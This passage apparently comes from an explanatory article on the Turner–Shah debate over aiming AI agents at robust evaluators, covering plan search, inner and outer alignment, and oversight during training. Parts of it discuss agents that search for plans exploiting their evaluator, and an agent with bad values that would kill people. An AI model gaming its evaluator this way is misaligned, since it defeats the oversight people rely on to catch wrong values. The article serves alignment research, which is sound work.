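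Turner called this exactly backwards. An agent that considers every possible plan has to work to protect its evaluator from the worst ones, whereas a sensible agent avoids that work by not considering the worst ones. He said he objects only to making a high evaluation the goal, not to planning itself. He also said he had no way to get the benefits of search without the risks, and that an agent like value-child would kill people if it had bad values.

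His point about wasted effort is convincing for a search through all possible plans, but practical planners do not search that way. Bakshi and Bose's planner searched only variations of a reasonable plan, which took little computation and sometimes helped but sometimes did harm. Developers would therefore still be tempted to use this kind of search and would need to know whether they could trust the evaluator.

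### Where the two sides ended up

Turner restated his case in a follow-up essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. He describes robust evaluation as unnecessary, extremely hard and unnatural, and argues that there are plausible ways to train an agent without it. He rejects every approach that aims an agent at a robust evaluator, but does not object equally to everything researchers have called "outer alignment" (choosing the right objective) and "inner alignment" (getting an agent to pursue it). A later forum review of posts from 2022 agreed that robust evaluation is extremely hard, and judged the essay the most important on Turner's theory of values.

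Turner later reread one of his original essays and was still pleased with it, but called it a "medium-sized insight" into how agents think. He thought it sometimes applied to people and might eventually apply to language models trained or prompted to act as agents.

Shah claimed only that it was unclear which of the two designs would work better, not that they were the same. He would use a robust evaluator to oversee an AI during training and accept whatever motivations resulted. He thought that most AI systems in the near future would probably end up with direct goals, even if developers trained them with evaluation-based methods such as human-judged debates between AIs.

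Turner agreed that such training would produce agents with direct goals, and welcomed this, but he disagreed with Shah about what to research next. Shah wanted to keep working on better oversight, because developers need it to notice when an agent has learned the wrong value. Turner thought this risked wasting effort on trying to build evaluators that no agent could exploit, and wanted more work on how rewards affect what a network learns to value.
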